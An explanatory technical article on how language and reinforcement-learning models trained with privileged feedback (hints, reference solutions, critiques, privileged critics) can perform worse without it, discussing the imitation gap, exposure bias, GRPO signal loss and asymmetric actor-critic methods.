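# Reasoning models that depend on training-time feedback they will not have in use

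## What feedback a model sees in training and what it lacks in use

After a large language model learns to predict text, developers train it further on tasks such as solving mathematics problems and puzzles, writing programs and using a computer. During this training, the model often gets help that its users will not supply. A program may check each answer against a solution key, a stronger model may criticise a first attempt before the second, or the prompt may include a hint for a hard problem. Researchers call such help privileged information, a term that *Privy to the Foil* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) traces to Vapnik and Vashist (2009). This information is relevant to the task and available in training, but absent from the input in use. For language models, *AVSD* (2026) lists examples including reference solutions, final answers, demonstrations, reward models and feedback from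 the environment.

Trainers add this help because it makes learning faster, or possible at all. But the model can learn something that works only while the help is there. Its scores may climb all through training, yet a user without hints or a solution key may get a poor answer, perhaps a worse one than from a model trained without this help.

### Reinforcement learning with a checker

A policy is the model seen as a rule that gives each prompt x a probability distribution over responses y, written π(y|x). The model writes y one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A response sampled this way is called a rollout.

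A verifier is any program or model that judges whether an answer or a step is correct. For mathematics, it can be as simple as a program that compares each generated answer with a reference solution, as in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026). An oracle is a verifier that is always right, usually because it already has the answer.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the policy samples answers, the verifier returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and an update makes the rewarded responses more probable. The aim is to maximise the expected reward, which here is the probability of a correct answer. The method is inefficient because, as *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) points out, one number at the end of a rollout is the only feedback on hundreds of tokens.

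GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used algorithm for this kind of training, scores each rollout against others for the same question. It samples a group of rollouts, say eight, and computes each one's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight are correct, the mean is 0.25, and the advantage is about +1.73 for each correct rollout and −0.58 for each wrong one. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the correct rollouts and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones.

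If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is 0 and the question contributes nothing to the update. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that a wrong approach shared by the whole group incurs no penalty. A group of all-correct answers also contributes nothing, but in that case the model has less left to learn.

How often a group of rollouts contains both right and wrong answers depends on p, the chance that a single rollout succeeds. For a group of G rollouts, the probability is 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula as part of the score it gives each candidate hint for a question whose whole group failed. With eight rollouts, about 99% of groups are mixed when p = 0.5, but only about 8% are when p = 0.01. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) proves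 that the expected learning signal shrinks in proportion to p as p approaches zero, and when p is zero, no amount of sampling will produce a signal.

Questions that a model gets wrong on every attempt are common. In *Off-Context GRPO*, Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 answers from a 7-billion-parameter model to each of 5,586 intermediate and advanced problems in MATH, a standard collection. All 64 answers were wrong on 595 of the problems. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) followed 64,000 prompts through training with eight rollouts each, and many went for long stretches without one correct rollout, especially with a weaker model. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls problems like these the dead zone. Ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of that paper's own set of hard problems within 16 tries.

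Agrawal and colleagues gave the model hints by putting increasingly long prefixes of the reference solution into the prompt. Success on hard MATH problems rose from 9% with no prefix to 79% with the full solution. With hints, groups of sampled answers again include both correct and incorrect ones, so the update has a training signal. It is less clear what that update teaches the model about solving the problem without the prefix.

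### Three routes into training

In training, a policy can read the reference answer itself, learn from a target set by a teacher that has seen the answer, or receive only a reward computed from it.

In-context feedback is help that the trainer puts in the prompt, where the model being trained reads it and continues from there. Xia and colleagues give the example of a model that fails to simplify an expression. The hint may name a strategy ("try factoring the left-hand side") or give the step itself, x² − 5x + 6 = (x − 2)(x − 3). A critique placed between two attempts is also in-context feedback, as are the skill notes that some trainers give to software agents and, as *AHEAD* (2026) describes, remove at test time.

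A teacher provides a less direct target. In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model as the student, with extra information in its prompt. Robert and Qader illustrate this with a multiplication problem. The student's prompt is "What is 3 × 4?", and the student writes an answer. The teacher's prompt contains the question, the solution "12" and an instruction to reason its own way to the solution. The teacher computes the probability of every possible next token at each point in the student's answer, without writing an answer of its own, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The solution therefore affects the training signal at every token, although it is never in the student's prompt.

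Training can also use feedback without putting it in the policy's input or its targets. Ordinary training with a verifier does this, since the solution key only determines whether the reward is 0 or 1. Some methods add a critic, a second network that estimates partway through an answer how likely it is to succeed, so that training can assign credit to particular tokens. In *Le Critique*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) trained a model to fill in a Sudoku one cell at a time, giving the critic the solved grid and the policy only the puzzle. The critic isn't needed after training, so its inputs need not match the policy's, as *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) argues.

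The same feedback may be used in several ways. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that repairs a reported bug in a software project. The test suite implicitly defines success, and error messages go into the agent's context while it revises its patch. Developers later fine-tune the model on its successful and failed attempts. Anyone asking whether such an agent depends on tests needs to specify which of these uses will disappear.

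### What training maximises and what users get

Write f for the feedback and ∅ for its absence. Training with in-context feedback maximises

J_aided(π) = E[r(x, y)], with y drawn from π(·|x, f),

whereas the user of the finished model gets

J_unaided(π) = E[r(x, y)], with y drawn from π(·|x, ∅).

The problems and the reward are the same in both lines, and only the input differs. J_aided does not depend on π(·|x, ∅), the policy's output distribution without the hint. If a policy is stored as a table with one row per input, "problem with hint" and "problem without hint" are separate rows. Training on the hinted problems changes only the hinted rows, so the policy can reach the best possible value of J_aided with any unaided accuracy from 0 to 100%.

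Unlike a lookup table, a neural network uses the same weights for every input, so changing its response to one input also changes its responses to others. Most training with hints relies on the hope that those other responses change in the right direction. Agrawal and colleagues call this effect back-generalization, a term they take from earlier work. They stress that nothing guarantees it, and they construct a small example in which sharing weights does harm.

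The case has one problem and two ways of reasoning. A shortcut always succeeds with the hint and never without it. A robust method succeeds with probability β in either condition. If the policy picks the shortcut with probability θ, then

J_aided = θ + (1 − θ)β and J_unaided = (1 − θ)β.

Training on hinted prompts pushes θ to 1, but the unaided objective is maximized at θ = 0. With β = 0.6, the trained policy is always right with the hint and never right without it, while the robust method would have scored 60% in both conditions. This result assumes that θ is the same with and without the hint. A model that took the shortcut only when the hint was present, and otherwise used the robust method, would lose no accuracy. Experiments are needed to determine which of the two a real network resembles.

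*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that answers, reads a critique and answers again. If training adds up the rewards of both attempts, the sum includes an unaided term, because the first attempt comes before any critique. Self-distillation trains the model's distribution without feedback, π(·|x, ∅), but it trains it to match a teacher instead of maximising J_unaided. Venkatraman and colleagues observe that this changes which policy counts as best, and that the teacher may favour reasoning the student cannot reproduce from its own input. If feedback is used only in the reward or in a suitably built critic, the objective is still J_unaided.

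### Three findings that are easy to confuse

Aided accuracy is accuracy with the training-time feedback present, and unaided accuracy is accuracy with it absent. The feedback gap is the difference between them for one and the same model:

feedback gap = aided accuracy − unaided accuracy.

Withdrawal harm compares two models, both without feedback:

withdrawal harm = unaided accuracy of a matched model trained without the feedback − unaided accuracy of the model trained with it.

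"Matched" means the same starting model, the same problems and the same amount of training, as nearly as the experimenters can manage.

Suppose a model solves 80% of problems with hints and 50% without. The 30-point feedback gap shows only that the model uses the hints. Whether it learned to work alone depends on its unaided score before training. If that score was already 50%, training did not improve its unaided performance. Whether the hints did harm depends on the unaided score of a control trained without them. If the control scores 60%, the withdrawal harm is 10 points, even though the model is no worse than before training, because it missed an improvement that the control made. If the control scores 45%, the harm is −5 points, so training with hints helped despite the 30-point gap. A gap of zero does not prove that the model learned to work alone, since it may simply ignore the hints.

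Song and colleagues used GRPO to train two versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They trained one on single attempts and the other on pairs of attempts with a critique in between. They then scored first attempts only.

| Task | Before training | GRPO, single attempts | GRPO with critiques | Withdrawal harm (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 2.1 |
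| Binary Matrix (puzzles) | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | −82.5 |
| Shortest Path (puzzles) | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 0.1 |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 0.3 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 3.3 |

Song and colleagues' table is poor evidence that losing critiques after training harms a model. They conclude that training with critiques brings little gain on the first attempt, which is true on most rows when the comparison is with the single-attempt control. But the gain over the starting model can be large, as on Knights and Knaves, where the score rose from 5.8% to 35.2%. On Binary Matrix, training with critiques made the model far better at working without them. Only the AIME result fits a model that never learned the unaided task and also trails its control, and AIME has thirty questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points. With a different set of training problems,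 the sign of the difference flipped on both mathematics benchmarks.

Agrawal and colleagues come closer to finding this dependence. They reimplemented three earlier methods of training with partial solutions and tested every model without the partial solutions. At 7 billion parameters, all three methods beat ordinary GRPO. At both 3 billion and 1.5 billion, two of the three scored below it. In the largest shortfall, the method scored 16.4% and GRPO scored 17.6%. The model had scored 17.2% before any training, so it did get worse in that run. They suspect that small models cannot absorb the mismatch between the objectives with and without partial solutions. This is a reasonable guess, but the smaller models had one training run each and most of the differences are under a point. The GRPO control had also barely moved from its starting point, because the training set consisted of problems on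 which it almost never earned a reward.

### Why the feedback goes missing

The most obvious reason a model lacks this feedback in use is that users usually ask questions because they don't know the answers. A verifier that checks answers against a known solution then has nothing to compare them with. Programmers are in a similar position when they ask for a new function that has no tests yet.

Feedback is also expensive to provide. The critiques in the experiment by Song and colleagues came from a model with 235 billion parameters, about thirty times the size of the learner. Running it beside every answer would defeat the purpose of deploying a small model. Tayal and colleagues add that labelling individual reasoning steps is expensive, and that checks by external tools cause delay and require infrastructure. Users also want a good answer the first time, as Song and colleagues remark, and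 a critique can be written only after that answer exists.

Some domains have no checker. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* that rule-based verifiers are scarce outside tasks with checkable answers. Feedback there tends to be a remark such as "Good start, but the code can be more efficient", which requires someone to have read the work.

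Some feedback is still available in use, and relying on it is not a defect. A coding agent that can run its programs for a customer gets the same kind of error messages as it did in training, and Song and colleagues distinguish code execution from human critiques for that reason. A large feedback gap in such an agent means it makes good use of its tools. Often only part of the feedback is lost. For example, the customer's machine still reports crashes, but the hidden tests that scored the training runs are no longer available. The ∅ in the second objective should then stand for the feedback that remains.

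## Why learning from better-informed examples can fail

Two ideas that predate today's language models help predict when a learner will do worse without the help it had in training. The first is that a learner can fail when it copies an expert who has more information than the learner will ever have. The second is that a learner trained only on correct beginnings can fail when it must continue from its own mistakes.

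### Privileged information as an advantage

Vapnik and Vashist (2009) proposed privileged information as a way to learn from fewer examples. Ordinary supervised learning uses pairs (x, y) of an input and its label. Vapnik and Vashist added privileged information x*, in which a teacher explains the example. *Unifying distillation and privileged information* (Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with a biopsy, where x is an image of the tissue, x* is an oncologist's report on the image, and y indicates whether the tissue is cancerous. The report is available during training, but the finished classifier gets only the image.

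In theory the gain can be large. With n examples, the gap between a classifier's error in training and its error on new cases shrinks like 1/√n on hard problems, but like 1/n on problems where the classifier can fit every training label. At the faster rate, a thousand examples can shrink the gap as much as a million would at the slower rate. A learner can reach the faster rate on a hard problem if it knows in advance how far each training example will fall on the wrong side of the boundary between the classes. A teacher could not supply these distances directly, so the method of Vapnik and Vashist estimates them from x*. This works well when the reports make the difficult cases easy to recognise.

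Lopez-Paz and colleagues combined this idea with distillation, in which one model learns to match the output probabilities of another. Their teacher learns to predict y from x*, then assigns label probabilities to every training example. The student receives only x and learns to match a weighted mix of these probabilities and the true labels. Whether this beats training without a teacher depends partly on how closely the best possible student can match the teacher from x alone. More data does not reduce any remaining mismatch, but the trainer can give the true labels more weight.

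A student that lacks its teacher's information learns to average the teacher's answers. This averaging can be disastrous when the student has to act, but it is useful in classification. Suppose 100 biopsy images look alike, and the teacher also sees reports that identify 70 of them as cancerous. A student trained on the teacher's verdicts learns to answer "cancerous" with probability 0.7, which is the right probability for anyone who has only the image.

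### The imitation gap

Let π_E(a|x, f) be an expert that chooses an action a after seeing both the input x and the feedback f, and let π(a|x) be a student that sees only x. Training the student by cross-entropy minimises

L(π) = E[−Σ_a π_E(a|x, f) log π(a|x)].

Now hold x fixed. The term log π(a|x) does not depend on f, so the average over f affects only the expert's probabilities:

L_x(π) = −Σ_a π̄(a|x) log π(a|x), where π̄(a|x) = E[π_E(a|x, f) | x].

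Cross-entropy is smallest when the two distributions are equal, so the best student is π = π̄, which chooses each action as often as the expert does on average over the possible values of f.

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) proves this result and calls the difference between teacher and student the imitation gap. *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs* (Warrington, Lavington and colleagues, 2020) proves a version in which the student gathers its own experience. There, the average is over the hidden states the student could be in, given what it has observed. Both proofs assume that the student can represent every policy that depends only on its own input, so the gap remains even with unlimited capacity and data.

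Suppose a prize worth 1 lies behind one of two doors, with equal probability. The expert knows which door and opens it, earning 1. The student does not know, but it can look before choosing, which reduces its reward by 0.1. Since the expert opens each door half the time and never looks, the student learns to do the same. It earns 0.5 on average, when it could have earned 0.9 by looking first.

If a control trained on reward alone learns to look, the withdrawal harm is 0.4. More demonstrations only make the student copy the wrong policy more exactly. Consulting the expert in new situations doesn't help either. If the student happens to look, the expert's recommended action is to open the door with the prize, so the student learns what to do after looking. But the expert never recommends looking, because it already has the answer and looking would only reduce its reward by 0.1.

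Averaging can lower the student's chance of winning even when it has no option to look. If the prize is behind the left door 70% of the time, the student opens that door 70% of the time and wins with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, whereas always opening the left door would win with probability 0.7. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) constructs one-step problems with two states and two actions in which imitation falls short even with infinite data. The guaranteed shortfall approaches a quarter of the maximum reward as the student's observations become uninformative. In the 70% example, always taking the student's most probable action fixes the problem. No such fix can make the student look when looking is an option, because the student has learned to look with probability zero.

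Warrington and colleagues measured these failures in two small grid worlds, where each action loses 2 points, reaching the goal gains 20 and hitting a hazard loses 100. In Tiger Door, a button reveals where the goal is, but the imitating student never pressed it. It walked straight to a possible goal and averaged −54, whereas pressing the button first would have scored 2. In Frozen Lake, the student could not see a patch of weak ice that the expert could. It crossed the lake directly and averaged −26.6, compared with 4 for walking around. Reinforcement learning from the student's own observations also failed to find a good policy with the computation allowed, which helps explain why trainers turn to experts.

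Reinforcement learning after imitation may not correct what the student learned from a better-informed expert. Weihs and colleagues describe a problem with four doors. One opens with a fixed code, which the student has to discover by trial and error, and gives a reward of 1. Of the other three, one gives a reward of 2 and two give −2, and only the expert knows which is which. The expert always opens the door with the reward of 2, so the imitator picks among those three at random and gets −2/3 on average. To improve, it must stop choosing those doors and then find the code, which is practically impossible if the code is long. Starting reinforcement learning from the imitator is therefore worse than starting from scratch.

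Imitation is safe when the student can work out from its own input what the expert saw. Cai and colleagues prove that it is also efficient if the previous state, the last action and the new observation together determine the current state. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) study the case where the student can nearly, but not fully, work out what the expert saw. They show that, for a student that has learned the right average, the loss is at most twice the sum, over all steps, of the probability that its best guess at the hidden state is wrong. In their simulated walking tasks, imitation became less competitive with reinforcement learning as they added random noise to the motors. Training the expert with extra motor noise could make it a better teacher, even though it was no longer an expert for the original task.

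Language models are also trained with privileged teachers, as in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026). When f is the reference solution to a mathematics problem, a student with unlimited computing power could derive the answer from the problem alone, so f is not strictly missing information. But for a real network with a limited number of tokens, the answer may be as uncertain as the location of the prize. The equivalent of looking is then work such as trying a small case, substituting a result back into an equation or starting again with another method. An expert that has the solution needs none of this work, so the theory predicts that its students will commit to an answer too early and check too little.

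A policy that reads f itself can learn to stop looking even without imitating a demonstrator, much as in the shortcut example of Agrawal and colleagues. If a note in its prompt names the right door, opening that door at once earns a reward of 1, while looking first earns 0.9. Reinforcement learning therefore makes looking less probable, and the change may carry over to prompts without a note.

### Exposure bias

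Language models normally learn by teacher forcing, which means predicting each token of a reference text from the true tokens before it. In use, they predict from their own earlier tokens instead. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. The correct prefix is thus a kind of privileged information that almost every language model has had in training. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) points out that one early mistake can put a model in a state it never encountered in training, which makes further mistakes more likely.

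Their remedy, scheduled sampling, gradually introduces the model to its own output. Before each token, the training program randomly chooses whether the model reads the true previous token or one it predicted itself. At first the program nearly always chooses the true token, but predicted tokens become more likely as training goes on. For image captions, this raised BLEU-4, a measure of overlap with human captions, from 28.8 to 30.6. A model that read only its own tokens from the start scored 11.2, presumably because its early output was too poor to learn from. Replacing the model's predictions with random words scored 29.2, so a small part of the gain did not depend on practice with the model's own mistakes. The random choice between tokens is a forerunner of methods that randomly mask feedback in the prompt.

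Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show how such mistakes can add up. Write C(π) for the expected total cost of a task with T steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Suppose the student disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the states that the expert visits. Then

C(π) ≤ C(π_E) + εT².

At each of the T steps, the student has a chance of about ε of making its first mistake. After that, it may face situations its training examples didn't cover and incur the maximum loss on each of as many as T further steps. The extra loss is therefore at most about εT², and this bound is tight because in some problems the extra loss does grow with T².

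A better bound is available if ε instead measures disagreement in the states that the student itself visits. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Then

C(π) ≤ C(π_E) + uεT.

If the expert can always recover quickly, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows only as εT. But if a single mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u can be as large as T, which brings the bound back to εT². With T = 50, ε = 0.02 and u = 1, the extra cost is at most 1, whereas the εT² bound allows 50, or one unit for every step of the task.

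Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to make ε small in the states the student reaches. The student first learns from the expert's demonstrations. It then acts on its own, and the expert labels each state the student reached with the action the expert would have taken there. The trainer adds these examples to the earlier ones, retrains the student on all of them and repeats. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to uT. In DAgger's guarantee, ε is the lowest error that any available student can reach on the collected examples. That error stays high when the expert has privileged information. At the two doors, a student that has not looked will disagree with the expert half the time, however many rounds it trains.

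### Fifty steps with and without a verifier

If each step of a 50-step solution is wrong with probability 0.02, the chance of getting all 50 right without help is 0.98^50, or about 36%. If an oracle checks each step and allows one retry, a step ends up wrong only if both attempts fail, which has probability 0.02² = 0.0004. The chance of a flawless solution then rises to 0.9996^50, or about 98%.

This calculation assumes that steps fail independently and at a constant rate, that retries are as reliable as first attempts, and that the model never repairs a mistake unprompted. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) assume a constant success rate p and no self-correction, and derive that a model's chance of a flawless run falls to s after ln s / ln p steps. By this formula, the chance falls to one half after about 34 steps without the oracle and about 1,730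 with it. They offer the formula only as an illustration, and *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that independence is a poor assumption for models that keep reading their own earlier output.

The feedback gap here is 62 points, but the withdrawal harm is zero if a control trained without the oracle is equally reliable at each step. The harm appears when the control has learned something that the oracle made unnecessary. Suppose the control notices half of its own mistakes and redoes those steps, again with a 2% risk of error. Each step then fails with probability 0.0102, the control solves about 60% of the problems, and the withdrawal harm is 24 points.

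Exposure bias is one possible explanation for such a difference. If the oracle has every wrong step replaced before the model continues, the model never practises continuing from a wrong step. When only flawless solutions count, errors after the first make no difference, so the model does worse because it fails to notice the first error and go back.

### Which remedy fits which failure

The imitation gap can appear at the first action, even in a situation the student has seen thousands of times. Exposure bias takes effect only after the student has left the expert's path, and it can arise even when both receive the same input.

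Scheduled sampling and DAgger address exposure bias by training the student in states that it reaches itself. They do not reduce the imitation gap as long as the same expert provides the training targets. To close that gap, a trainer has to give the student the missing information, reward it for results or change the expert.

Weihs and colleagues train an auxiliary policy to predict the expert's action from the student's input. The student imitates the expert where this prediction succeeds and learns mainly from reward where it fails. At the two doors, the auxiliary policy could not predict which door the expert would open, so the student would learn from reward there and could discover that looking increases its reward. After looking, it could safely copy the expert. Warrington and colleagues instead adjust the expert to maximise the reward of the student that copies it. Such an expert would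 learn to look even though it doesn't need to. In *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025) analyse another option, which is to give the privileged information only to the critic.

Exposure bias does not fully explain some failures of teacher forcing. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) recounts an argument by Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) about tasks in which the first token of an answer requires planning and the rest follow easily from it. Given the true prefix, a model can predict the later tokens by copying a simple pattern, so it gets little training signal for planning. In use, it chooses the first token badly. It makes this mistake before it has read any errors of its own, and in that respect the mistake resembles a shortcut learned from a hint.

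### How much exposure bias matters for language models

Researchers disagree about how much harm teacher forcing does. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that it leaves models overconfident and unable to recognise their own errors, so their reasoning collapses once they drift. *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?* (2026), however, lists work that questions the size of the effect in open-ended text. The effect may depend on the kind of data. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) cites evidence that accumulated errors do little harm in text, but finds a considerable drop in quality when a model of audio tokens has to continue from its own output.

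Excess accumulated error is a common measure, which *DistillLens* (2026) takes from Arora and colleagues (2022). It compares a student's total divergence from its teacher when the student writes its own text with the total over the same length if the teacher had written every prefix. If the totals are 13 and 10, the excess is 30%. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) reports that, in a model that reads both images and text, the difference between two such totals grows as answers get longer. But that difference would grow even if the excess per token stayed constant, and a student can diverge from its teacher and still answer correctly.

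More recent theory is also less alarming. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies students trained with the logarithmic loss, the usual loss for language models. It assumes that the student can represent the expert exactly and uses the same parameters at every step. If the expert always makes the same choice in the same state, the student's shortfall then grows in proportion to T rather than T², and methods like DAgger cannot improve on this without further assumptions. This is consistent with the result of Ross and colleagues, who take the error per step as given. Under the newer assumptions, the chance that the student departs from the expert anywhere in a sequence depends on the number of demonstrations, with no separate factor for length. In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the student's shortfall did not grow with the length of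 the task.

Privileged information breaks the assumption that the student can represent the expert. If the expert's choice depends on f and the student cannot infer f, no student of any size can represent the expert. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study this kind of mismatch in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* and name privileged information as one possible cause. They prove that the trained student's error, measured as a squared distance between distributions, can then exceed that of the best available student by a factor proportional to the number of steps. This holds for any objective that adds up losses token by token, including those in DAgger-style methods. A better-informed teacher can therefore bring back the accumulation of errors that the logarithmic loss would otherwise prevent.

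Even where exposure bias exists, training a model on its own earlier choices to correct it can do more harm than the bias. *S²LMR* (2026) trains a system to retrieve documents in several steps. On long inputs, training on the system's own noisy earlier choices did more harm than training on correct ones. At the length used in training, the two versions scored within 0.04 of each other on exact match.

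The most direct evidence on reasoning models comes from Sinha and colleagues. They gave models a dictionary that assigns a number to each word, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. They rewrote the earlier answers to control how many were wrong. Models that answered without intermediate reasoning were less accurate at turn 100 when a larger share of their earlier answers was wrong. This was true even of models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfectly accurate when the history contained no errors. Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not get worse, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

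Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may push a model towards succeeding at the task rather than merely continuing its context. Methods such as GRPO also train a model on its own rollouts, including the mistakes, so they avoid the mismatch that teacher forcing creates between training and use. A verifier that removes errors partway through a rollout would partly restore that mismatch. The reasoning models in this experiment had a further advantage because their context held the answers from earlier turns but not the reasoning behind them. They could work out each new turn afresh, which is easier than finding a mistake in the middle of a solution they are still writing.

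## Feedback that reaches only the reward or the critic

The imitation gap arises because the student copies choices that depend on information it lacks. A trainer can instead use that information only to judge the student's own choices, so the student gets the same kind of input in training as in use. The main method of this kind, the asymmetric actor-critic, comes from robotics, where a simulator has the exact state of the scene but the robot will have only its sensors.

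### One update, step by step

An actor-critic algorithm trains a policy, called the actor, alongside a critic that estimates future reward. The algorithm uses these estimates to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. In the asymmetric version, the actor reads the history h, which is everything it has observed and done so far, while the critic also reads the hidden state s.

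The actor draws an action a from π(a|h). The environment returns a reward r and moves to a new state s′, and the history grows to h′. Leaving aside the discount that many algorithms apply to later rewards, the trainer computes

δ = r + V(h′, s′) − V(h, s),

where V is the critic's estimate. If the critic expected 0.4 before the action and 0.7 after it, with no reward in between, δ is +0.3. The trainer then changes the actor's parameters θ by

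Δθ = α δ ∇_θ log π(a|h),

where α is a small step size. A positive δ makes the action more probable in that history and a negative one makes it less probable. The trainer also moves V(h, s) towards r + V(h′, s′).

The hidden state s affects the actor's update only through δ, a single number. The term log π(a|h) does not contain s, so the actor never takes s as an input. After training, the developer discards the critic and keeps the actor, which needs only h. The actor's aided and unaided accuracy are the same, so its feedback gap is zero by construction. Withdrawal harm is still possible, because a bad critic can leave the actor worse than a control trained without the privileged information.

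### A critic that reads only the hidden state

Baisero and Amato (2022), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, show that a critic needs more than the state when the actor cannot observe the whole state. The state determines how the environment will respond, but future reward also depends on what the actor will do, which depends on the actor's history. Two histories can support the same beliefs about the state and still lead the actor to behave differently. A critic without the history must give both the same estimate on average, so it is wrong about at least one of them. Baisero and Amato add that, for an actor with memory, the value of a state is generally not well defined, because the state does not record how long the episode has run.

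Cai and colleagues give an example with two states, two possible actions and a single step, shown here with illustrative numbers. State 1 always produces signal A, and state 2 produces A or B with equal probability. The actor responds to A with an action that earns 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. It responds to B with an action that earns 0.8 in state 2. The states' values are therefore 1 and 0.4. Suppose the two states are equally likely once the actor has seen A. The average of the state values is then 0.7, but the actor's expected reward is only 0.5, because the value of state 2 includes reward that the actor earns only after seeing B.

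The two-door example from the previous section shows how such an error affects learning. The prize again gives a reward of 1, and looking reduces the reward by 0.1. Suppose the actor looks one time in ten, opens the correct door whenever it has looked, and otherwise guesses. Its average reward is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54. A state-only critic receives the prize's location but not whether the actor has looked, and under the update above its estimate settles at 0.54 for both locations. Looking does not move the prize, so the estimate stays the same and the δ for looking is −0.1 + 0.54 − 0.54 = −0.1. For a guess, the average δ is 0.5 − 0.54 = −0.04. Looking gets the larger penalty, so the actor looks less often, even though looking yields 0.4 more reward on average than guessing.

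If the critic also reads the history, its estimate after a look is 1. The δ for looking becomes −0.1 + 1 − 0.54 = +0.36, and the δ for guessing is −0.04, so looking is ahead by 0.4, the correct difference. With the state-only critic, the difference is 0.4q − 0.1, where q is the probability of looking. An actor that starts with q below a quarter will therefore learn to stop looking, as the imitating student did, even though no expert showed it what to do.

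Baisero and Amato prove that a critic with both inputs is unbiased for any policy and any environment. Write Q(h, a) for the expected reward after taking action a in history h, and Q(h, s, a) for the same quantity when the state is also known. Averaging the second over the states that are possible given h yields the first. Since log π(a|h) does not involve s,

E[Q(h, s, a) ∇_θ log π(a|h)] = E[Q(h, a) ∇_θ log π(a|h)],

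and the right-hand side is the ordinary policy gradient. The theorem concerns exact values, so a critic that is still learning can mislead the actor whatever its inputs.

They compared the critics on eight navigation tasks that require finding and remembering information, with 20 runs per setting. In the two versions of Heaven-Hell, the agent has to visit a priest to learn which branch of a fork leads to heaven, and only the critic given both history and state trained an actor to do this. In two tasks that required the agent to remember a colour, the history-only critic worked as well as the one with both inputs, while the state-only critic failed completely. This failure is a case of withdrawal harm, even though the policy had its complete input throughout. The state-only critic was competitive on one of the eight tasks.

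### What the extra information buys

If the asymmetric update has the same average as the ordinary one, it is not obvious why the hidden state should help. Baisero and Amato conjecture that it acts as a ready-made feature, so the critic doesn't have to infer the situation from a long history. This explanation fits mathematics problems with one correct answer well. The problem already determines the answer, so V(h, s) and V(h) are equal when s is the answer, and providing the answer only saves the critic from having to solve the problem. Venkatraman and colleagues gave their Sudoku critic the same kind of input, the solved grid.

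Lambrechts and colleagues identify another benefit, for actors that keep only a summary z of their history. Two histories with different implications can end up with the same summary, which is called aliasing. Their bound on an ordinary critic's error is a sum of four terms:

error ≤ ε_td + ε_app + ε_shift + ε_alias.

The first term shrinks as K^(−1/4) with the number of updates K. The next two come from the critic's limited form and from a mismatch between the situations it trains on and the later ones whose estimates it relies on. The aliasing term grows with the distance between what the full history implies about the state and what the summary implies, and more training does not reduce it. It vanishes when the critic receives both s and z, because together they determine the probabilities of everything that follows. A related term in the bound on the actor's performance also vanishes.

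The analysis assumes a linear critic, a policy that is log-linear in fixed features and a fixed rule for updating the summary. It also requires every policy during training to keep visiting the situations and actions that the best policy would use. One remaining term can be larger with the asymmetric critic, because a policy that takes only z as input has to fit advantages that vary with s. The analysis compares upper bounds, so it explains why an asymmetric critic might learn faster but does not prove that it will. A language model with its whole solution in context does not discard history as the summary does, so it should gain less from this effect.

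Trainers often have some privileged information but not the full state. In *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2026) prove that the critic can use any signal whose distribution depends on the current state without biasing the gradient, provided it also receives the history. Their proof averages over the signal, as Baisero and Amato's does over the state. The signal can even be an expert's recommended action, which would create an imitation gap if the policy were trained to match it but does not when it is only an input to the critic.

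Any signal given to the critic has to be fixed before the action that the critic is judging. A reference answer meets this condition, but the final verdict on the same rollout does not. If the critic received the verdict that a rollout was correct, it could predict a reward of 1 from the start. Every δ would then be zero, and the actor would learn nothing from the rollout's success.

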